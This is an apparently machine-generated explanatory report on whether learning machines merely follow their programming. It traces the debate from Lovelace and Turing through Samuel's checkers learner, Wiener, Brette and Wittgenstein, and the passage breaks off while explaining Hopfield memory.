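# Whether machines learn as people do, and whether computers only follow their programming

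## The claim that computers only follow programming, and the reply from learning

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, wrote that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The engine was Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, which would have taken its instructions from punched cards. People usually trace the modern claim that computers only do what people program them to do to her sentence. A common reply is that many computers now learn, and that they learn in the same way as people, by storing information in patterns and changing those patterns through repeated feedback. On this view, the claim is either false of learning machines or true of people as well. The dispute matters to philosophers, computer scientists, neuroscientists and lawyers, and much of it depends on what "only", "program"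 and "the same way" mean.

### What Lovelace was asserting

Lovelace's notes accompany her translation of an article on the engine by the Italian mathematician Luigi Menabrea. Scientific American recounts that they ran to three times the length of the article. Near the start of the last one, Note G, she warned that people tend to overrate a new thing and then underrate it once disappointed. She then wrote the famous sentence saying that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truths.

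Most people who quote Lovelace's sentence mention only the limit it places on the engine. A close reading in The American Scholar, which treats her comment as the definitive statement of what computers are, also finds a very large promise in the words "whatever we know how to order." In Note A, Lovelace set no fixed boundary on the engine's powers, and she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on.

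Lovelace also did not hold that people would know the results beforehand. She wrote in Note F that one could invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. And she did not think the engine would always do what its users wanted. The mechanism might be unerring, but "the cards may give it wrong orders". Babbage never built the engine, so nobody ran her own program in her lifetime. People who have since run it on modern computers found that it too gave wrong orders, because two variables were swapped in a division, according to the encyclopedia entry *Note G*.

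It is doubtful that Ada Lovelace meant to rule out machines that learn. The physicist Douglas Hartree thought she meant only that the machines of her day showed no sign of that ability. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quoted Hartree's remark with approval, then gave his own reply that machines often took him by surprise.

### Three readings of the modern claim

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called it a "false belief" that computers can do only what they are programmed to do (*Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, 1967). An unnamed AI researcher quoted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) called almost the same statement "intuitively obvious, indubitably true". Both were defending the prospects of intelligent machines, and they probably agreed about how a computer works. They read the statement differently, and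 it has at least three readings.

On the execution reading, a computer's instructions, present state and input determine every step it takes. A pocket calculator fits this well, because pressing the same keys in the same order from the same starting point always leads to the same steps.

The origin reading is that a computer's makers put in everything that comes out of it. A talking doll with ten recorded sentences, for example, can say only what someone at the factory recorded.

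On the control reading, a computer does only what its makers intended or could foresee. When a passenger presses 4, a lift goes to the fourth floor because its designers meant it to.

Either reading can fail while the other holds. When a phone's autocorrect replaces a colleague's surname with another word, the control reading fails, because nobody intended the change and probably nobody foresaw it. The execution reading still holds, since the phone carried out its instructions exactly. Lovelace's bug is the same sort of case. The execution reading can also fail while the control reading holds. Turing described a computer with a random element, one of whose instructions might be to throw a die and store the result. If the die is physical, the instructions and the machine's state no longer fix the next step (unless one counts the throw as an input), yet a lottery company could install such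 a machine precisely because it does what the company wants.

The origin reading is harder to test, because people disagree about what would count as originating something. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned to play the board game Go, played the now famous move 37 in its match against a champion, and no expert had anticipated the move's value. That surprise refutes the control reading whether or not the move was original. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, accepts that the move forced experts to rethink the game but denies that it was original. She argues that it was one of the many moves the rules allow, and that finding it took only what she calls operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. Originality, in her view, would need the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's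 own. Someone with a less demanding standard could reply that the origin reading, as worded above, requires only that the makers put in the knowledge that this move was good, and they did not.

### A spam filter, written and trained

A program is a set of instructions that fixes what a machine does at each step, given its state and input. Turing explained the idea with the example of a human clerk who calculates from a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. In a machine, a stored table of instructions replaces the book. A typical instruction might be to add the number in one storage position to the number in another and put the result back.

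A programmer who wants to keep junk mail out of an inbox can write rules for a filter. If the subject line contains "lottery", the filter moves the message to the junk folder, and if the sender is in the address book, it leaves the message alone. The rules contain only what the programmer already knew about spam, so when spammers start writing "l0ttery" with a zero, the filter misses the message until she adds a rule.

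She could instead write a filter that learns. This filter stores a number for each word, starting at zero. It adds up the numbers for the words in a message and sends the message to junk if the total is above zero. These numbers are weights. In a network, a weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and here it sets how strongly a word affects the result. The programmer also writes a learning rule, a fixed procedure by which the system changes its own stored values in response to experience. Her crude rule adds 1 to the weight of every word in a spam message that gets through and subtracts 1 from the weight of every word in a good message sent to junk. It changes nothing if the message was classified correctly.

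The filter then needs examples, each labeled by a person. The first is "Claim your lottery prize". All the weights are zero, so the filter lets the message through, but the person has labeled it junk, so the weights of its four words rise to 1. The second, "your dentist appointment", is a good message, but "your" gives it a total of 1, and the filter wrongly sends it to junk. The weight of "your" drops back to 0, and "dentist" and "appointment" fall to −1. The third, "claim your prize today", scores 2 and correctly goes to junk. After three messages, the filter treats "prize" as a sign of junk and "your" as uninformative, although the programmer wrote neither rule.

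The labels are feedback, which is any signal of how far a learner's output, prediction or action was from what was wanted or what happened. Prediction error is the difference between what a learner predicted and what happened. Training is the period when the weights change, and deployment is the period when people use the finished model. Many filters have fixed weights by then, so a new kind of scam will get past them until somebody trains them again. Others keep adjusting each time a user clicks "this is junk".

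The trained filter has no single entry for the lottery scam. What it has picked up about the scam is spread across several weights, and the weight for "prize" also affects how it handles an email about a school prize-giving. Holding information across many connection strengths, with no separate entry for each item, is called pattern storage. A table of word weights is a very small example. Deep neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of units, have billions of such numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that because training tunes these numbers automatically on large datasets, it is hard to work out what any one of them is for or what procedure the whole network follows.

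The execution reading still holds, because each addition and subtraction followed from the programmer's instructions, the current weights and the mail. But the program's behaviour is now harder to predict from the instructions alone. Two copies of her program, one trained on a dentist's mail and the other on a lottery company's, would sort the same message differently.

Many people seem to think of chatbots as systems whose behavior was written by programmers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked Americans what a chatbot does when it answers a question. About 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. So the claim that computers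 only follow programming often rests on a mistaken idea of how the machine works. Correcting that idea removes one reason for the claim, but doesn't by itself show that the claim is false.

### The parity argument

The steps below set out the reply from learning, which this report calls the parity argument because it puts people and learning machines on a par.

1. People store information in patterns, spread over many connections between nerve cells.
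2. Repeated feedback changes those patterns, and the changed patterns affect what people do next.
3. Learning machines store information in patterns and change them through repeated feedback in the same way.
4. If two systems store and change their patterns in the same way, then "it is only following its programming" is true of both or false of both.
5. Therefore the phrase applies to people and learning machines alike, or to neither.

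Biology and computer science can test the first three steps. The fourth usually goes unstated, and no experiment could settle it, because it concerns what "following programming" means. A critic might accept everything about patterns and feedback but reject step 4, arguing that a machine follows programming because somebody designed its learning rule for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the brain's.

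The argument is older than today's learning machines. The researcher in Creative Computing held that a person thinks and creates because of the program biology supplies and the changes experience makes to it. A thinking computer would likewise need a program that responds to its surroundings, diagnoses its own failures and alters itself. This version does not depend on patterns of connections, a part of the argument that owes more to researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. According to the National Academies' profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he believed in the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the field was writing explicit rules, that intelligence could emerge from large networks learning from experience.

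The most compact statement of the reply comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1996), in *Granny Objections to Computers' Having Minds*, a list of eleven objections that he posted with short answers and an invitation to support or rebut them. "Computers only do what they're programmed to do" heads the list. He gives four rejoinders:

- A program is just a set of mechanical rules, and many human traits are programmed in that sense, for instance by the DNA in our genes.
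- Writing a program does not mean knowing in advance everything it would or could do.
- Programs can modify themselves, as people do.
- A code can come about with no programmer at all, as DNA did.

Of these replies, the point about foresight counts directly against the control reading but leaves the others untouched. The remark about genes applies something like the execution reading to people too, but it uses the word "programmed" very loosely, since a genome does not specify what a person will do on a given day. The point about self-modification is a small version of the parity argument. The spam filter modifies itself in one sense, since its weights change, but the learning rule that changes them stays as the programmer wrote it. The case of DNA shows that a program need not have an author, which counts against the view that following a program always means carrying out someone's wishes.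 It is less relevant to the spam filter, which did have an author.

### Raising machines or lowering people

"Both or neither" doesn't settle whether people and learning machines only follow their programming, but someone sure that people do more will conclude that learning machines do too. Minsky argued in this direction in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He wrote that the sceptics' arguments would imply that ordinary people can't think either, and he took that as a reason to drop the arguments. He thought that once a program can search a large memory of its own past for methods that worked on similar problems, it makes no sense to say that it does only what its programmer told it, because the programmer knows so little about what it will meet or remember.

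Someone sure that machines merely follow their programming can reverse the same argument and conclude that people do no more than that. Harnad leans this way in some of his other answers. To the objection that computers are mechanical and people flexible, he replies that on another scale "we're pretty mechanical" ourselves. To the objection that computers can't choose, he replies that it is not clear whether people can either.

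The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, objects to this second use. She quotes Baria and Cross, who argue that comparing brains with computers grants the mind "less complexity than is owed" and the computer more wisdom than it deserves. This complaint about what the comparison does to people doesn't weaken the premises, since a sound argument can still have ugly uses. But Bender also points out that children learn language through social interaction, in a shared situation with other people, while a language model's only input is the form of text. If that difference affects how the learning works, step 3 is doubtful.

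### The same process, at which level?

Step 3 depends on the words "in the same way", and the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) showed why such words need qualification. He observed that "process" is a very broad term that covers both addition and making a cup of tea. He proposed that understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

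The top level is the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way the device represents its inputs and outputs. For example, it may represent numbers as ordinary decimal digits and add them from the right with a carry. The lowest level is the physical parts. A child adding on paper may be using the same procedure as the register with quite different parts, and two engineers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that carried out a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

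At each of Marr's levels, we ask a different question about the same device. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are not levels of size, with small parts at the bottom and the whole system on top. The two spam filters solve the same problem (the top level) and could run on the same laptop (the bottom level), but they differ at the middle level, where one checks a list of conditions and the other sums weights.

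Marr used the distinction to rebut a popular objection, that brains differ fundamentally from computers because brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. He replied that this is a difference of procedure, and that anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run serially, so it gives no reason to think a computer could not perform the same tasks. The reply is good, but it supports the parity argument less than it might seem to, because performing the same tasks makes a computer similar to a brain only at the top level.

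Statements about brains and AI that sound opposed often describe different levels. Hinton's idea of networks that adapt like neurons mainly concerns the procedure of learning from experience instead of following written rules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) points to the brain's "astounding cellular diversity", which is a fact about its parts, so both can be right. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models, placing the network's weights and units at the physical level. Even that level may be too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, divides it into a system's own causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. A chip might match a brain in the first and have no counterpart to the other two.

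At the top level, step 3 means only that people and trained models both get better at tasks through feedback, which is easy to accept. At the physical level it is false, because nerve cells are not transistors. The serious question is about the procedure, particularly whether the rule by which a brain changes its synapses resembles the one training uses to change a model's weights.

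## Conceptual arguments about what a program fixes when a machine can learn

Before comparing the learning rules of brains and machines, we need to ask how much a program fixes when the machine running it can learn. The spam filter's instructions determined every step it took, yet they contained no particular weight for the word "prize". Philosophers and engineers have long disagreed about whether such a machine still does only what people told it to do, and many of their arguments go back to Turing's 1950 paper.

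### Turing on surprise

Turing answered two versions of Lovelace's objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied by asking who can be certain that his own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. This is a parity argument against the origin reading. It doesn't establish that machines originate anything, but if an origin must be free of all teaching, we will have trouble finding one in people too.

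The other version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing preferred this version because it is a more direct challenge, and he replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and then be astonished by the result of the experiment. He expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative mental act on his part, so the machine deserves no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the machine contributed anything.

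His explanation of why people believe the objection is more useful. He thought they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The assumption is often convenient, he wrote, but people too easily forget that it is false. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication does not know the product of two eight-digit numbers just by looking at them. In this report's terms, people wrongly infer the control reading from the execution reading, because a programmer can fix every step without foreseeing where the steps lead.

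### The child machine and the rules that change

Near the end of the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection. He imagined someone injecting an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile below critical size responds similarly to a neutron, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, but that a few are supercritical and respond to one idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, and admitted that he meant the comparison to encourage belief and that it proved nothing.

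Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, which would be quicker than writing an adult mind directly. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people would need fifty years to write an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

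Turing proposed to teach the machine partly by reward and punishment. It would be built so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward became more likely. He pointed out that this presupposes no feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. Rewards and punishments also carry little information. Turing's example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and who would be hit many times before getting it right. The teacher would therefore also need "unemotional" channels for giving orders in some language.

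A learning machine may seem paradoxical, because learning seems to change its rules, yet those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. Turing agreed that the complete rules never change. The rules that change during learning are lesser ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass a tax law and repeal it under the same constitution, and someone who has read only the constitution cannot work out this year's tax rate. (Americans can amend their Constitution, but only by a procedure it lays down.) In the spam filter, the instruction to add 1 to the weight of every word in a missed spam message is part of the constitution, while the rule that "prize" counts towards spam is an ordinary law that next month's mail could repeal.

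So the program fixes how the lesser rules change, but what they are at any time also depends on the machine's history. The execution reading still holds, but the origin reading is harder to defend, since part of the output comes from the machine's input. Turing stressed the effect on control. He thought a teacher would often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, people try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and even there they manage it only with a struggle.

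Learning machines were Turing's main answer to Lovelace's objection, and scholars have come to read him that way. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's interest in them relates to her objection rather than the mathematical one based on Gödel's theorem about the limits of logical systems. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) treats preprogrammed machines as irrelevant to Turing's test, because using one is like having "a man inside". It quotes his remark that a machine without learning, however elaborate, would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake, and that nobody could correct it by argument. If this is right, Turing accepted much of Lovelace's objection. He thought it applied to machines whose makers had written out their responses, and he wanted to build a different kind.

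### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Some people argue that if each person had a definite set of rules for regulating his life, he would be no better than a machine. They conclude that people cannot be machines, because there are no such rules. Turing rejected this conclusion, though he agreed that nobody can write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver stops at red and goes at green, but a fault may light both lamps together. She may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause some new difficulty later.

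The reasoning fails even if both premises are true. Cats have four legs and dogs are not cats, but it doesn't follow that dogs don't have four legs. Similarly, living by a definite set of rules might be only one way of being a machine.

Turing thought the argument seemed plausible because people confuse two kinds of rule. By "rules of conduct" he meant precepts that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as stopping at red lights. By "laws of behaviour" he meant laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If the argument is about laws of behaviour, its logic is sound, since Turing held that being some sort of machine implies being subject to such laws, and vice versa. But nobody has shown its premise, that no complete laws of human behaviour exist. People look for such laws by scientific observation, and they could never search long enough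 to be sure there were none.

Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program followed a complete law, which Turing had written, but an observer would not have found it from the replies.

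The same distinction applies to deep neural networks. Nobody can list the precepts by which a network with billions of weights sorts its inputs, although ordinary arithmetic governs everything it does. Anyone who concludes that humans cannot be machines because nobody can write down the rules they live by would also have to conclude that the network is not a machine, which is absurd. It is a similar mistake, at least on the execution reading, to infer from the lack of written rules that the network no longer follows its programming.

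### Arthur Samuel's checkers program

Turing's learning machines were mostly hypothetical. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built one that played checkers (draughts) and described it in enough detail to separate his own contribution from the machine's. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

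Samuel wrote the rules of checkers and a method for looking ahead into the program. It worked out the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on, usually at least three moves ahead and sometimes as many as twenty. It scored each resulting position and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board position, such as how many squares a side could move to and how many of its kings stood near the centre. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. He did not supply their weights or even specify whether a given feature was good or bad.

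To find the weights, the program played as two players, which he called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same scoring formula throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. If Alpha scored a position at 6 and then, a move later, looked ahead again and got 10, the earlier score was probably too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's contributions agreed with such differences, and it set the weights from these records. If a record turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. If a feature came last too often, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and put another in its place. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula.

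The difference between the two scores is a prediction error, but the later score is only a better-informed estimate from the same formula that the process is trying to improve, not the outcome of the game. Samuel saw that this was a logical difficulty. Left to itself, the program might settle on features that have nothing to do with good play. It could, for example, count the squares on the board and always predict that number perfectly, because it never changes. He prevented this by including a fixed term for the advantage in pieces, which the learning procedure could not alter. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He described the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

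The program found the sign and size of every other weight. During a first series of 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program played very poorly at first, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. In a second, steadier series, after 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the largest weight belonged to a term that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. Kings in the centre came next with a quarter of that weight, and the twelfth term had less than one sixteen-thousandth of the largest weight. Samuel chose none of these figures. During part of that series, a programming error kept Beta from taking over Alpha's formula, so the machine did what he had written but not what he had intended.

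Arthur Samuel's checkers program couldn't invent features, because he had no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also tried and failed to define some concepts that expert players seem to use. The program's openings stayed weak, and after 28 games it had still not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king held a double corner.

Accounts differ on how consistently Samuel's checkers program beat him. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener says that it defeated Samuel rather consistently after about a day of play, but that Samuel was no expert and could win again after a little more instruction and practice. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that the program was by then beating him consistently. These victories are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. Samuel told Burck that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, using no information that a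 person couldn't have, and a pocket calculator beats its designer at long division without having learned anything. The program's weights are better evidence that it produced something Samuel had not put in.

### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Samuel drew the opposite conclusion from his own program, in answer to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Hong (2004) opens *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, his history of that decade's debates, with Wiener's article.

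Wiener noticed that people who believed machines only follow their programming often concluded that machines must always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was the checkers program. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could beat the person who programmed them, and that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He also thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy, although he granted that the list of factors they could consider was rigid.

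Wiener's case for the loss of control rests more on machines' speed than on their originality. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but they may do so long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another example is the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. In both cases the harm comes from carrying out an order to the letter, and the factory need not even be able to learn. So Wiener's warnings count against the control reading but presuppose something like the execution reading.

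Samuel replied in *Science* in September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's".

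Wiener and Samuel were mostly defending different claims. Wiener denied that the maker stays in control. Samuel used the wording of the origin reading, but his argument that everything the machine does follows from what the programmer specified supports the execution reading. To conclude that nothing new comes out, he must also count the consequences of what someone put in as put in. By that standard, anyone who writes down the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. One can talk that way, but it relies on the assumption that Turing called a fallacy, and it fits badly with Samuel's own description of the right weights as "unknown and unspecified".

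Samuel's claim is strongest for the games the program played against itself, because nobody from outside contributed anything. When it played against people, their moves helped to set its weights, so they contributed something that Samuel didn't. Wiener wrote that such a machine absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent. Outsiders contribute much more to a spam filter trained on strangers' labels or a language model trained on strangers' writing.

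Wiener later stated his position more carefully. He wrote that the designer has "in one sense" built in the machine's unexpected intelligence, but need not have foreseen all its new habits. He thus accepted the execution reading but still denied the control reading. In the same passage, he asserted that the machine's way of learning was "no different in principle" from that of a person learning checkers. As a claim about procedure, this was a guess, because he gave no evidence about how people learn the game.

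Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people arises only on the execution reading, because it would take magic for a machine to depart from its instructions without malfunctioning. Someone can say that Samuel did not know the weights, and could not have predicted them, without believing in magic or holding any view about the human will. Samuel warned that those who disagreed with him would have to accept that people are as mechanical as machines. That is one side of the parity argument, and others gladly accepted it. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, held that man is no more or less determinate than the computer. In their view, a man's genes program him at birth, and the rest depends on how he absorbs and uses what life gives him. Samuel found this conclusion unattractive enough to use as a warning, but the extracts contain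 no argument that it is false.

Samuel held this position for the rest of his career. In 1964 he expected programs that modify their own rules, and even the way they modify them, but insisted to Burck that no machine would do this until someone had shown it how. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, dismissed Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified". Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, called computers "obedient servants" that will learn if people tell them to learn and tell them how. He also liked to say that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are. His work on checkers supports only part of that claim, because he had to know more than the machine about learning but could know less about the game.

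He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He told Burck that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. In 1959 he had already set aside what he called the neural-net approach, in which rewards and punishments shape a randomly connected network, because he found it far less efficient than a network designed to learn one particular thing. Today's deep neural networks are closer to the approach he rejected. Their makers usually supply no list of features, so even less of what the networks can do comes from what their makers knew about the task.

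### Whether brains are programmable

Newell and Simon's idea that genes program people, and Harnad's similar remark, treat biology as a kind of programming, which the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks is a mistake. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), he argues that a system is programmable only if it has elements, such as synaptic weights, that somebody can change at will to achieve a goal. He then asks who or what could do this to a brain.

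The genome contains no map of the brain and no list of synaptic strengths, which counts against the idea that evolution programs the brain. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops, so a mutation might lead to a bigger brain or a different fold, but not to a new connection between two particular neurons. Besides, programming means laying out instructions with a goal in mind. Brette argues that anyone who says evolution does this is describing intelligent design instead of natural selection.

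The other candidate is the brain itself, which changes its own synapses as it learns. Brette replies that particular biological processes govern these changes, so they are not arbitrary. For example, a cat cannot "self-program" to play chess.

Brette traces the confusion to the way scientists model the brain. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of simplified on-off neurons can carry out any logical function, provided that someone chooses the right connection weights. The modeller treats these weights as parameters, which only the modeller changes. While the model runs, the weights stay fixed and the neurons' activity varies. Brette argues that the brain has no such division, because its synapses change as part of the same ongoing process as everything else and no outside user sets them. Nobody calls a heap of transistors a computer just because someone could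 wire it to carry out any computable function.

This is a good argument against loosely calling genes programs, but it works less well as a way to separate brains from learning machines, because a network in training fits much of the same description. Its weights change lawfully at every step, following a learning rule. Neither the spam filter nor the cat can turn itself into a chess player. The philosophical paper *Instrumental Robots* (2020) makes the related point that systems built with machine learning do not perform their core tasks by a fixed procedure that a programmer wrote. If synaptic plasticity is not programming because it is lawful change, then training the weights is not programming either.

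Two differences between the network and the brain remain. The first is that someone wrote the network's learning rule for a purpose, while nobody wrote the brain's. This is the critic's objection to step 4 of the parity argument, and Brette's remarks on evolution strengthen it. The second is that an outsider can stop the network's training and overwrite its weights. Samuel, for example, could return his program to an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, they are parameters in exactly Brette's sense, and an engineer can copy or replace them.

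This outside access seems to be a difference in the system's situation more than in how it works. Suppose a manufacturer built the spam filter and its learning rule into a sealed chip, with weights that no one could write to. The filter could no longer be reprogrammed, yet it would learn from each labelled message exactly as before. Or suppose surgeons could one day set every synapse in a patient's brain to a chosen strength. Her brain would then be programmable by Brette's definition, even if no surgeon ever touched it and she went on thinking just as before. Brette could consistently answer that being a computer is a relation to a user, and that the sealed chip is no longer a computer. But then his conclusion that people are not computers would have little bearing on whether the two learn differently. Outside access matters a great deal to the separate question of who can correct a system.

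Brette says a programmable system offers "a way by which a user can provide instructions" so that it behaves in a certain way. A further difficulty is that this description seems to fit Turing's human clerk, who calculates from a book of rules, as well as it fits a laptop. An obvious reply is that the clerk follows his instructions while the laptop merely runs them, but this requires an account of what it means to follow instructions.

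### Following a rule and conforming to one

Behavior conforms to a rule when it fits the rule, as a planet's orbit fits Kepler's laws. Following a rule means treating it as a standard for what one does, so that one can get it wrong. A toddler who happens to step only on the white tiles of a floor conforms to the rule "keep off the black ones". Her older sister, who is playing a game of avoiding the black tiles, follows the rule, and she can step on one by mistake and notice her mistake.

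Ludwig Wittgenstein showed in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) how hard it is to say what following a rule involves beyond acting in accordance with it. He imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2 and does it perfectly up to 1000. The pupil then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and his. Giving him a further rule for interpreting the first one doesn't help, since he might misapply that too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in how people apply the rule. People acquire this grasp through training, and it depends on a shared practice in which they correct one another, so a person can think they are following a rule when they are not.

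Turing described the clerk and the machine differently. The clerk "has no authority to deviate" from his rules, which one would say only of someone who could deviate. Of the part of the computer that carries out instructions, Turing wrote that its builders construct it so that obedience "necessarily happens". On this description, a processor conforms to its program but doesn't hold itself to the instructions. It isn't quite like the planet, because a stored instruction is one of the causes of what it does, and changing the instruction changes the next step. If a worn part makes an adding circuit give 5 for 2 plus 2, the circuit still conforms to the laws of physics, and its answer is an error only by the standard of the people who meant it to add. Turing called such faults "errors of functioning" and defined them as cases where the machine doesn't behave as its designers intended.

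The spam filter changes its weights whenever a label differs from its output, which the circuit can't do. A defender of learning machines might say that this gives the filter a standard of its own. But the filter conforms to its learning rule just as the circuit conforms to the rules of addition, and it can't doubt a label or treat one as a reason.

Turing described a child machine that would come closer to acting on a rule for a reason. Its store would hold statements of different standing, including established facts, conjectures and things said by an authority. From "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it could derive the order to do its homework, and its construction would then make it start. If it came to reject the statement that its teacher is always right, it would lose that reason for doing homework. The last step is still automatic, but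 it is not clear that this disqualifies the machine, because on Wittgenstein's account people also run out of reasons at some point and then simply act as they were trained to.

A processor "follows" its programming only in the sense that it conforms to it. Synapses conform to the laws of chemistry in the same weak sense, so the parity argument succeeds, but it shows only that both systems behave according to laws. In the stronger sense, people follow rules, but processors and synapses do not. Whether a trained system as a whole ever does would depend on how it handles reasons and correction, not on whether it is made of processors.

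## Mathematical comparison of how patterns are stored and updated

Step 3 of the parity argument depends on brains and learning machines storing patterns, and changing them through feedback, in the same way. It isn't enough that synapses and trained weights both conform to laws, because planets do too. Storage and change need separate treatment, because a system can store patterns without feedback.

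### Two memories in one set of weights

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when two nerve cells are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them grows stronger. *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, by the Nobel Committee for Physics, lists this idea among the early influences on artificial neural networks. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield used Hebb's idea to design a simple memory. Every unit in his network connects to every other unit but not to itself, and each connection has the same weight in both directions.

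In the usual modern version, a unit has the value +1 when it is firing and −1 when it is not. To store a pattern, one multiplies the values of each pair of units and adds the product to the weight between them. The product is +1 if the two units agree and −1 if they differ. With several patterns, the weight is the sum of these products:

weight between units i and j = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ + …

This goes a little beyond Hebb's idea, since the connection between two units also strengthens when both are silent. To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. It multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight of that unit's connection to the one being updated, then adds the results. If the total is zero or more, the unit becomes +1, and otherwise it becomes −1. The process stops when no unit changes.

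Two patterns for a network of eight units are uncorrelated if they agree at four units and differ at the other four.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

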